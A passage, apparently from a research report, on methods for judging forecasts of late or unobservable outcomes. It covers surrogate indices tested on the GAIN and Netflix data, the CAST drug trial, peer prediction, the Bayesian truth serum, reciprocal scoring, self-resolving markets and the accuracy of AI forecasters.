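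Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions, taken together, have no implications that an analyst could test with only the two data sets, because no one in the data has both a known treatment and a known late outcome. An analyst can find out whether an index works by trying it on an old experiment whose late results are already known.

### The California job-training test

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. MDRC, a research organisation, evaluated it with a randomised trial. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over the whole period, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

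Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. Their old records covered 13,725 people at the Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego sites. The early measurements were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
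|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was almost twice as high. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and the early gains faded. The index allowed for this fading because early jobs at the other sites had often not lasted either. It did nearly as well on earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter against an actual gain of $249.

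The test was a little easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 30% of the total effect and did not need to be predicted. Over the remaining 30 quarters, the index still implies an average effect of 5.0 points, compared with an actual effect of about 5.3.

Since the late results were available, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions directly. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held up well, but comparability did not. Riverside's participants worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records and background, a gap three times its standard error. The index still gave a good estimate of the treatment effect because a uniform gap raises the predictions for both arms equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The error would have remained if an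 early job had predicted a smaller increase in later work in Riverside than elsewhere.

If we drop either comparability or surrogacy, the six quarters of data do not show whether the programme helped or harmed. The effect lies between −18.6 and +12.4 points if we drop only surrogacy, and between −7.6 and +19.4 points if we drop only comparability.

The known long-run result also showed that six quarters were enough. An analyst who had stopped at three would have predicted 4.2 points, with a standard error of only 0.4, which doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest a public library of indices that have matched the long-run results of several experiments, so that an analyst evaluating a new training programme could use an index that had worked for earlier ones. This would help with jobs programmes, which governments try often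 and can assess within a decade, but a library for adult outcomes of preschool would grow very slowly.

### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Technology companies have far more experiments to learn from. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users different versions of its product and compares what they do. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 such tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, covering 1,098 versions in total. They asked whether an index built only from the outcome's daily values over the first 14 days would have led to the same decisions as waiting 63 days.

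The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have been right that often. The 95% figure also looks slightly too high. According to the paper, the index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, so the two methods can have agreed on at most about 92.5%.

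Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significant positive effect. Using the index, it would launch 65 of every 100 versions that qualified at 63 days. It would also launch about 17 that did not qualify, though none of these had a significant negative effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that the 35 missed launches are worth accepting, because Netflix would need only 53% more tests to make up for them and two-week tests could in principle allow up to four times as many.

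This is good evidence that the index works for small, frequent changes to one product. The model's training data came from the same members before the test or from another test of the same kind, so comparability was an unusually safe assumption. The 63-day average included the 14 days of data used in the index, and 63 days is still a short time, even for a subscription business.

*Evaluating for the long term*, an August 2026 study of industry practice, found that practitioners use the name "surrogate index" loosely, with some applying it to a short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor. Such a figure can be a sensible rule of thumb, but the guarantees that Athey and colleagues derive apply only if the three assumptions hold.

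### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed them. The trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. It randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so the treatment had succeeded on the early measurement before the comparison began.

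NEJM Journal Watch reports that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythms, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, puts the risk of such deaths among patients taking them at 3.6 times the placebo group's.

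An index built from the records of earlier patients would have predicted fewer deaths, because patients with fewer extra beats had always had a lower risk. More records would have made this wrong prediction more precise. The treatment harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture, and the investigators still could not explain it in their final report. They discovered the harm before the trial was due to end because they were counting deaths. If a programme's outcome arrived after 25 years, investigators would have no outcomes to count for most of that time.

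The review also argues that doctors applied CAST's findings too broadly. The trial had enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack, and its results justified a warning for patients like them. But doctors extended the warning to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. This is the comparability problem again, since a relationship found in one group may not hold in another.

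### When people optimise the index

So far, researchers have used the surrogate index to evaluate programmes that were not designed to raise it. If funding depends on the index, people will design programmes to raise it, and the older records provide little evidence about such programmes.

A surrogate index can be a better target than a raw early result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A policy based on the surrogate index did better, and after the first month the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

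Even a surrogate closely related to the outcome can lead to the wrong treatment decisions. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) studies rules for deciding whom to treat, person by person, and constructs a case in which a rule based on the surrogate treats nobody, although treating everybody would be best. To see how this can happen, suppose a treatment lowers everyone's early score by one point and raises everyone's late outcome by one point. Scores and outcomes can still be almost perfectly correlated if scores differ between people by 50 points and late outcomes follow them closely, but a rule that treats only people whose scores would rise would treat no one.

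A surrogate can lead to treating the wrong group even when the treatment moves the surrogate and the late outcome in the same direction. Suppose the treatment raises one group's early score by two points and its late outcome by one, and another group's early score by one and its late outcome by three. Relying on the early score leads to the right decision if there is money to treat both groups, but if there is money for only one, it leads to treating the first group, even though the second would gain more in the late outcome.

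A decision-maker needs to know how much the outcome changed when past treatments changed the surrogate. Hart and colleagues estimated this by comparing preschool programmes, and found that an extra unit of initial skill gain went with only 0.13 units of adult gain. Netflix has enough tests to make such estimates routinely. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company fitted a new proxy metric to the effects found in past tests, then used 123 of those tests to compare rules for deciding which changes to launch. Netflix adopted the metric and has since computed it for 257 tests.

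The remaining errors do more harm when people search through more options, as Manheim and Garrabrant noted. Suppose one training design in a thousand is a scheme that pays employers to keep participants for the first six quarters and no longer. It adds three early quarters in work, so the index predicts 3.6 more years in work later, but the true figure is zero. No other design reaches even one year. A ministry that compares four designs has a 0.4% chance of including such a scheme. One that searches 10,000 will almost certainly find one, and the index will rank it first.

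*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains the general pattern by how often extreme values occur. If extreme true benefits are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest-scoring options keeps working. As extreme errors become more common, searching further for high scores first stops helping and then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* adds that the result depends on whether the errors are related to the goal, and suggests combining several proxies to reduce the errors. At Netflix, Zhang and colleagues found that both the estimated effects and the index's errors had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. They don't report which had more, though this would determine how far Netflix could safely optimize for the index.

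Two recent papers suggest ways to detect a failing surrogate sooner. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable a surrogate is and looks for groups of users among whom it fails, since an average across all users can hide these failures. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) covers systems that repeatedly choose among options, such as what to recommend, and treats early results as imperfect indicators of the long-run outcome. Both methods need late outcomes to keep arriving, as they do every few months at a streaming service.

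### Hanson's chain of yearly totals

Hanson suggests a different way to avoid waiting, which is to define welfare one year at a time. Each year's total would combine that year's measured welfare with the next year's total. He describes this in words, and as a formula it is

W(t) = (1 − d)·w(t) + d·W(t+1),

where w(t) is welfare as measured in year t, W(t) is the total for that year, and d is a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.97, this year's measurement counts for 3% and next year's total for 97%. Next year's total contains 3% of next year's measurement, and so on without end. The weight on everything after the first 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

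Hanson would use next year's total as it will be defined next year, so the agencies would not have to keep calculating welfare by every definition a legislature has ever passed. But a contract on W(t) cannot pay until W(t+1) has a value, and the obvious choice is the market price of next year's contract. Traders could then settle up every year, with 3% of the payment depending on a measurement and 97% on other traders' estimate of next year's total.

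Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, works in much the same way. A program that is learning a board game estimates its chance of winning from each position. After each move, it adjusts the earlier estimate a little towards the new one. If it put its chances at 50% before a move and 60% after it, it might raise the first estimate to 51%. In the notation of the chain, with V for the program's estimate and a small number α for the size of the adjustment, the rule is

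V(t) ← V(t) + α·[(1 − d)·w(t) + d·V(t+1) − V(t)].

The program can learn from a move before the game ends, and the chain likewise gives traders feedback before the final outcome is known. If traders discover in 2027 that the pension system is short of money for the 2050s, the price of next year's total falls, and anyone holding this year's contract loses money immediately.

A game-playing program's early estimates may be nonsense, and at first it adjusts one bad estimate towards another. It improves because each game ends with a result, which corrects the estimate for the last position. That estimate later corrects the one before it, and over thousands of games the corrections reach the opening. Forecasts of a country's next thirty years can't be corrected through this kind of repetition, because the country goes through those years only once.

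An error that all the traders share can therefore last a long time. Suppose measured welfare is 0.50 and will stay there, but traders expect it to rise and price the total at 0.60. Someone who buys at 0.60 receives 0.03 × 0.50 + 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.597 a year later. The price was wrong by 0.10, but she has lost only 0.003, which she would hardly notice among ordinary price movements.

In a worse case, the contract's payouts don't reveal a pricing error for decades. Suppose welfare is 0.60 now and will fall to 0.40 in thirty years, when some neglected debt comes due. The correct total today is about 0.52, but traders who overlook the debt price it at 0.60. Each year the contract pays 0.03 × 0.60 (current welfare) + 0.97 × 0.60 (the next market price) = 0.60, so every trader looks perfectly accurate for thirty years. Someone who foresees the problem and sells at 0.60 makes nothing until other traders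 change their minds. Meanwhile, a bill that added to the debt and brought forward some of the benefits could pass every year.

### Why few people would trade on distant outcomes

Without the chain, traders would have to wait for the outcome itself. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if some event happens by 2046 costs 50 cents, and a careful trader works out that it is worth 55. If she buys and holds it, she expects to gain 10% over twenty years, or 0.48% a year. If the contract settled in a month, she would expect the same 10% gain in that month.

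Meanwhile, the trader's money is tied up for twenty years. In a bank at 4% interest, 50 cents would grow to about $1.10 in that time, twice what she expects from the contract. If the market pays no interest on stakes, she and everyone else would do better to leave the pricing error uncorrected. The market will then have few traders, and its price will carry little information.

If the stakes earn a return, as they do with Hanson's choice of base asset, tying up the money no longer costs her anything. But her discovery would still earn her only 0.48% a year more than she could have had anyway, in return for twenty years of risk. If the research cost her $10,000, she would have to stake $100,000 just to get it back. She would do much better if the price reached 55 cents within a year, because she could sell then and take the whole 10%. But other traders would have to agree with her that soon,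 and they have as little reason as she did to study the question.

Hanson recognises part of the difficulty. He counts long-run movements in overall prices among the main possible exceptions to the finding that speculative markets are hard to beat, and notes that risk and delay do most to discourage traders from correcting such errors. He is not very worried about thin markets. If a market attracts no trade, the existing policy stays in place, and a strict rule about what counts as a "clear" price difference guards against accidents. He also expects that a market with power over important policies would attract many traders, including some who want to profit from others' attempts to influence it. He points out that markets in laboratory experiments have combined information well with four traders trading $4 over four minutes, but those traders did not have to wait twenty years to be paid.

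A government could also subsidise trading, an option that Hanson leaves open. To raise the careful trader's extra return from 0.48% to 2% a year, the subsidy would have to add about $38,600 to her expected $10,000 gain on a $100,000 stake. A subsidy that large might be reasonable for a few decisions of national importance, but it would be hard to justify for every bill.

The remaining remedy is to shorten the contract. Hanson would cut off the sum after perhaps twenty years, or use the yearly chain. A market could also pay out on a surrogate index after two years. A trader who corrected a 50-cent price to 55 cents would then earn about 4.9% a year. That would give traders good reason to study the programme's effect on the index, but nothing else about the programme. A trader who knew that the training programme had merely moved hiring forward would still bet on 0.6 years.

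## Scoring forecasts of goods that cannot be observed directly

A surrogate index needs past records that include the outcome. Nobody has such records for the beauty of a city, the justice of a law, or what would have happened under a bill that a parliament rejected. Forecasters can still give opinions on these things, but scoring the opinions requires a substitute for the outcome. The available substitutes are a panel's verdict, other people's answers, the market's closing price, and the forecaster's own answers to other questions.

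### Forecasting a verdict

A sponsor can ask "Is this law just?", promise that a panel will rule on it in 2040, and score every forecast against that ruling as if it were the outcome. Hanson's commissions for ranking city centres would work this way, with traders betting on the median ranking.

Good evaluators are expensive, so a sponsor may want to use them on only a few cases. Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has proposed "prediction-augmented evaluation", in which forecasters predict how evaluators would rate every item and the evaluators then examine only some of them. Suppose a foundation has made 1,000 grants and evaluating each would cost $5,000. Evaluating them all would cost $5 million, but evaluating a random 20 would cost $100,000. Forecasters submit predictions for all 1,000 before the 20 are chosen, so each prediction has a 2% chance of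 being scored. If the foundation makes the prizes fifty times larger than it would if every grant were evaluated, a forecaster who doesn't mind risk has the same reason to be careful and honest about each grant. The foundation also gets an estimate for the 980 grants that nobody evaluates.

The evaluators have to choose grants at random. If they choose the most controversial ones instead, forecasters will work hard on those and neglect the rest.

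Hanson reports Peter McCluskey's suggestion for using bets to choose the welfare measure itself. Legislators would list many hypothetical choices between national outcomes, such as higher GDP or longer lives. Private groups would propose welfare formulas, and traders would bet on how often each formula's choices would differ from a jury's. The formula expected to differ least often would become the official measure. Juries or the legislature would later decide a random subset of the cases, and those decisions would settle the bets.

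Legislators who can't agree on how many dollars a year of life is worth may still agree on many particular cases. This scheme needs only the cases, but it would need a lot of them. With 100 cases, a formula's measured error rate is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the juries could hardly tell a 10% error rate from a 12% one. Jurors would also be judging whole countries from short written descriptions. If most of them overlook something that the descriptions leave out, a formula that also omits it will win.

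All these schemes reward forecasters for predicting an opinion. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a law is unjust but thinks there is a 70% chance that the panel will call it just. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximizes her expected score by reporting 70%. That is an honest forecast of the panel's verdict, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as her probability that the law is just, which is only 10%.

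A sponsor can partly check the panel by giving the same cases to a second one. If the two often disagree, the verdicts depend heavily on who is on the panel. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may share a mistake, which is quite likely if the members of both panels have similar backgrounds, such as all being retired lawyers.

The value of a verdict also depends on what the judges can learn before they give it. A panel that meets in 2040 to rule on a law passed in 2026 will have seen fourteen years of its effects, so forecasters who predict the ruling have to think about those effects. If a bill was rejected, the panel will have seen only what happened without it and will have to guess what would have happened if it had passed.

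### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

A sponsor without judges can compare respondents' answers. Paying people whenever their answers match is a poor method, because a resident who loves a square that most of her neighbours dislike will then say she dislikes it.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method, called peer prediction, in 2005. It rewards a resident according to how well her answer predicts other people's answers. Suppose everyone initially believes that either 30% or 10% of residents will like a new square, with both cases equally likely. A resident who likes the square treats her reaction as evidence. By Bayes' rule, she gives the 30% case a 75% chance, so she puts the chance that another resident likes the square at 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. A resident who dislikes the square arrives at about 19% by the same reasoning.

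The operator knows these starting beliefs and converts a "yes" into a 25% forecast that another randomly chosen resident will say yes, and a "no" into a 19% forecast. The operator then calculates the forecast's Brier score from that resident's answer. A resident who likes the square believes the chance is 25%, so she gets the best expected score by saying yes, even though she expects most people to disagree.

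Her reason to be honest is weak, however, because lying worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.004. The operator also has to know what residents believed at the start. If the operator wrongly converts "yes" into 35% and "no" into 27%, a resident who believes 25% does better by saying no. Residents could also all agree to say no whatever they think. Each would then score about 0.04, much better than the 0.15 to 0.19 they expect from honesty, and the city would learn nothing about the square.

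The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, doesn't require the operator to know anyone's starting beliefs. It asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + w · Σ_j x_j · ln(p_j / x_j),

where x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, y_k is the average of everyone's predictions of that share (a geometric average), p_j is her own prediction for answer j, and w is a positive weight that the operator chooses. The second term rewards good predictions. It is zero if she predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise. The first term is positive if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.

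In the example of the square, residents who like it predict that 25% will say yes, and the others predict about 19%. If 30% in fact say yes, the average prediction is about 20%, and a "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.204) = 0.38. The rest of the calculation gives these results for the first term:

| Answer | If 30% like the square | If 10% like it | Expected by a resident who likes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.38 | −0.66 | 0.12 |
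| "No" | −0.13 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

A respondent who knows she is in the minority still scores better by telling the truth. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each of them expects it to be more common than the average prediction.

MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes projects that apply the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used the same comparison between actual and predicted votes to find correct answers that most people get wrong. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. "Harrisburg" therefore gets more votes than people predict, which marks it as the better-informed answer.

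This method depends on a minority knowing the truth and knowing that others don't. The truth serum requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since seen or felt. It elicits people's honest opinions, which are more useful for some questions than for others. For example, the share of residents who like a square may be most of what there is to know about its beauty, but everyone could be honest and still wrong about what a rejected bill would have done.

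### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method for questions about consequences. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two independent groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question well should try to work out what good research would find.

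The method can also reward people for doing very little. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it alone. Karger and colleagues solve this by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that Bob and Charlie know it. Bob and Charlie then have to do the same work to match her answer, but they must also expect it to lead everyone to the same number. That assumption is more reasonable for an arithmetic problem than for whether a law is just, because people who have thought hard about justice still disagree.

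Private knowledge is another difficulty, since someone who has read an untranslated article may leave it out of her forecast because the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The paper also offers a model in which forecasters do best by reporting their own findings. The model assumes that they start with no shared estimate, but on most questions they have one. Suppose a well-known study predicts 100 million deaths, and a forecaster's own research, which is just as reliable, points to 200 million. Her best estimate is 150 million. She expects the other forecasters' research to point to 150 million on average too, so she expects their best estimates, which also take the study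 into account, to average 125 million. If she cares only about the prize, she lowers her forecast to 125 million. The others reason in the same way about her, and the adjustments continue until everybody repeats the study's 100 million. If forecasters care equally about the truth and the prize, she ends up at about 133 million. In the paper's model, a larger prize makes people work harder, but when forecasters share an estimate, it would also make them report less of what they learned.

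Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants for ten forecasts of quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices on 30 June. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group competed for prizes for the best Brier scores, the second competed for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments), and the third could win prizes by lottery. The table gives each group's median error relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations. Lower values are better.

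| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the two scored groups did about equally well (p = 0.40), and both beat the group that had no reason to be accurate. On the secondary measure, the group scored against outcomes did somewhat better (p = 0.03). That measure is doubtful because it adds up the squared errors of five estimates that are supposed to differ. Someone who says there is a 5% chance that the temperature will be below 60 degrees loses points if it is 75, even though her estimate may have been right.

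The main result is encouraging, but the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so they had good reason to be accurate. The participants who tried to match them also knew that they were experts. On a question that nobody can ever check, the reference panel couldn't be scored against the outcome either. The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match a well-motivated panel as to match reality, but not that two panels paid only to match each other will stay close to reality.

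A second study did use two such panels, each made up of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. They estimated American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then assuming the government immediately adopted one of eleven policies or one of two policy packages. Karger and colleagues report that the panels converged on recommendations that still look sound in hindsight. Because the forecasters were paid to converge, their agreement is weaker evidence than how the recommendations look in hindsight.

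*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes extending reciprocal scoring to distant scenarios and to the value of measures against human extinction. Such a method is most needed for these questions, but forecasters have little evidence of their own about them, so they are strongly tempted to repeat a well-known estimate.

### Markets that settle themselves

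A self-resolving market pays traders according to later forecasts or trades, without anyone observing the outcome. In the version proposed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds whatever she knows, and states a new probability. After each report there is a small chance that the market closes. The last report then takes the place of the truth, and a trader who moved the probability from q₀ to q₁ receives

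payment = r · ln(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)),

where r is the last report. Suppose she moved it from 50% to 70%. If the market closes at 80%, she receives 0.17 units of money. If it closes at 40%, she loses 0.17. An ordinary market that pays by the logarithmic scoring rule uses the same formula, with r equal to 1 or 0 according to what happened.

The last trader's report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's reports. But a trader near the end could profit by misleading her. In an example from the paper, a trader's evidence could either lower her estimate slightly, from 50% to 49%, or raise it to 99%, and she gets the evidence that lowers it. If the next trader knows very little and is the last to report, the first trader does better to claim 99%. The next trader believes her and reports about the same, so the lie earns the first trader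 about 0.64 units more than the truth would have.

Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by paying the last k traders a flat fee. Each trader knows that, unless she gets the flat fee, at least k people with their own evidence will report after her, and their evidence will mostly cancel the effect of a lie. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report, it has 100 traders on average. If k is 20, each trader has an 18% chance of getting the flat fee and can't tell in advance whether she will.

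The number of later traders required depends on how much each one knows. The paper bounds the gap between a trader's belief and the closing price she should expect. If each trader's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later traders are enough to keep the gap under one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 55% of the time, about 460 are needed. Evidence about the distant future is likely to be weak, so such a market would need a great many traders who each know something the others don't.

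The proof that traders do best by reporting honestly also needs a common prior, which means that all traders would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. When a trader sees the price go from 50% to 70%, she has to work out what the person who moved it learned, and she can do this only if she knows how that person interprets evidence. With a common prior, each report reveals the trader's evidence to everyone who trades later, so the last trader effectively has all of it.

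Suppose traders disagree about whether a law is just because they have different ideas of justice. Half of them think there is an 80% chance that the law is just, the other half think there is a 20% chance, and neither half will change its estimate after seeing the other's reports. If the last trader is equally likely to come from either half, the expected closing price is 50%. Every trader then earns the most by reporting 50%, even though none of them believes that estimate.

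Traders could also coordinate on an answer that contains no information. If everyone expects the market to close at 60%, whatever the evidence, nobody gains by reporting anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this pays nothing to anyone after the first trader, because nobody improves on the previous report, whereas honest traders with evidence expect to earn something. Traders therefore have a reason to avoid such an agreement if evidence is free. But suppose a unit of payment is $100 and a trader would have to spend $10 on research to move the price from 50% to 70%. Her expected payment is about $8, so she would do better to repeat the current price. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of research to future work.

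The first trader may even like this arrangement, because she earns about 0.64 units if she moves the price from 50% to 99% and everyone else repeats her report. The problem would be worse if the market paid each trader based on a report a fixed, even number of places later, instead of the last report. Traders could then alternate between 0% and 100% and claim unlimited sums.

Srinivasan and colleagues write that the few experiments on earlier methods of this general kind had mixed results, and that testing their own market is the most important next step.

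In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) looked for a practical use for the Carroll mechanism, which lets people trade on claims and on the links between them. For example, one claim might be that school should start at nine and another that teenagers sleep too little. The link is whether the second is a good reason for the first. No later event will reveal whether school should start at nine, or whether one claim is relevant to another. In the autumn of 2025, the project worked out much of the trading system but found no way to settle the markets on links. Brown and McCormick say the only lead that might prove promising is self-resolving markets.

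They particularly doubt the assumption that traders share a common prior, since the mechanism is meant for people who disagree about fundamentals. They conclude that a self-resolving market isn't generally truthful when traders start from different beliefs, and suggest that it might be little more than a vote weighted by money. The market also requires separate people with separate evidence. The operator of an anonymous online market can't tell how many people are trading, so the last 20 trades might all come from one person with 20 accounts.

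As one remedy, Srinivasan and colleagues consider settling a market only if its last few prices are close together. Questions on which people remain divided would then stay open, which at least reflects their disagreement accurately. They also mention letting trusted people trade last. This should work if such people exist, but the other traders would then be predicting a panel's opinion, as they would with judges.

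### Consistent answers and a good record

The remaining methods are ways to judge whether a forecaster can be trusted without scoring the forecast itself. They suit AI systems best because an AI can easily answer thousands of related questions.

One way to test an AI's forecasts of such goods is to check whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose an AI predicts that the city's index of adult welfare will average 62 if the city funds preschool and 58 if it doesn't, and that there is an even chance of funding. Its overall prediction should then be 60. If it predicts 65 instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and we can tell this without waiting 25 years for the outcome. Similarly, a 70% chance that a law is just and a 45% chance that it is unjust are inconsistent, because they add up to more than 100%.

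Passing such tests proves less than failing them, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong. If the correct predictions are 62, 58 and 60, an AI that answers 72, 68 and 70 is consistent but ten points too high every time. Relying only on consistency would also mean trusting a forecaster who answered 60 to everything and so predicted that the programme would have no effect.

Another check is to compare several forecasters' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking AI forecasters from two companies, FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely it was that Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because AI forecasters could easily share a mistake. They usually run on one of a few leading language models, which were trained on much the same text.

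The more ambitious approach is to rely on the AI's record. AI forecasters have done about as well as very good human ones on questions that people can check. They also have no money at stake, so they needn't care how an operator will settle the question. Astral Codex Ten therefore suggests simply asking the AI for the causal effect of a choice, even though nobody will be able to grade the answer afterwards. FutureSearch added this option to its product after seeing a draft of the post. The argument, which can be called the argument from transfer, runs as follows:

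1. The AI forecasts well on questions whose answers people can check.
2. The skill that makes it good at those questions also makes it good at this uncheckable one.
3. It will use that skill to answer the question as the user means it.
4. Its answer is therefore the best available estimate.

The second premise is the weakest, and there is some direct evidence against it. According to another Astral Codex Ten post, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. A conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election, differs only slightly from an ordinary one. Experts at the institute expected AIs to improve gradually at such questions but thought they were still behind the best human forecasters.

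Skill doesn't always carry over between checkable subjects either. Human and AI forecasters with excellent records elsewhere have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because they start from past rates of change, which works well for most subjects but badly for AI. People noticed this failure because the outcomes arrived, and they would miss the same failure on a subject that can't be checked.

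It is also hard to say in advance which questions a forecaster's track record covers. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, the two AI forecasters put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Its writer had hoped for a higher chance, and decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may be right, but users who can decide which questions an AI is good at after seeing its answers will tend to trust it when it agrees with them.

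The third premise has a problem that scorers cannot detect from any record of checkable forecasts. One AI forecaster might predict how well people will actually live, while another predicts the welfare figure that an agency will publish. Scorers have only the published figures, so the two forecasters will have identical records as long as they give the same answers to the questions those figures settle. They differ on how well people will live where the figures are wrong, which is what the user wanted to know but scorers cannot check.

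Researchers can at least test forecasters on questions that are closer to the ones that cannot be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like, to see the effect of that decision directly. They can then measure how much worse an AI is at predicting effects than at predicting ordinary outcomes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the drop may be similar in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict overall. This also assumes that results from one setting carry over to another, but it is a more modest assumption.

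Randomised trials, and lotteries like Boston's for preschool places, offer something similar with real people. If an AI correctly predicted the results of many such trials before researchers published them, we would have some reason to trust its forecasts of the effects of untried programmes. We would have less reason to trust its forecasts for programmes unlike any in the trials, and no reason to trust its judgement of whether a law is just, because no trial can test that.

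### Which difficulty each method addresses

An outcome can be late, unobserved or disputed, and AI forecasts and prediction markets mostly help with the first two. A panel of judges is most useful for disputed outcomes, because it gives terms like "beautiful" or "just" a definite meaning for scoring, though people who reject its standards have no reason to accept its verdict. A panel can also shorten the wait for a late outcome by ruling early, but it then has to forecast whatever hasn't happened yet. It can't observe what would have happened under an option that wasn't chosen.

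Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets can pay forecasters within weeks for predicting outcomes that are decades away or that nobody will ever see. Both methods require forecasters who agree on what the question means and have separate evidence about the answer, so they are of little use where the dispute is about values. The Bayesian truth serum can help a little there by showing how many people honestly consider a law just, but somebody still has to decide whether the majority's view should count as the answer.

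Researchers can immediately run consistency checks on forecasts of both late and unobserved outcomes, but these checks only catch errors. The argument from transfer would also cover both kinds of outcome if its second premise held. Trials and games can test that premise for some unobserved effects. For late outcomes, the test is whether forecasters who do well over a few months also do well over decades.

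## How accurate human and AI forecasters are, and over what horizons

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones. There is much less evidence on how well either group predicts the effects of a decision, and almost none on how well AI systems predict anything more than a year ahead.

### How an AI forecaster arrives at a probability

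Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models running inside a program that makes them research a question before answering it. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one built mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model starts at a probability of 50% and takes up to ten steps. At each step it can search the web, open a page or download a data series. It also keeps a short note of its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open.

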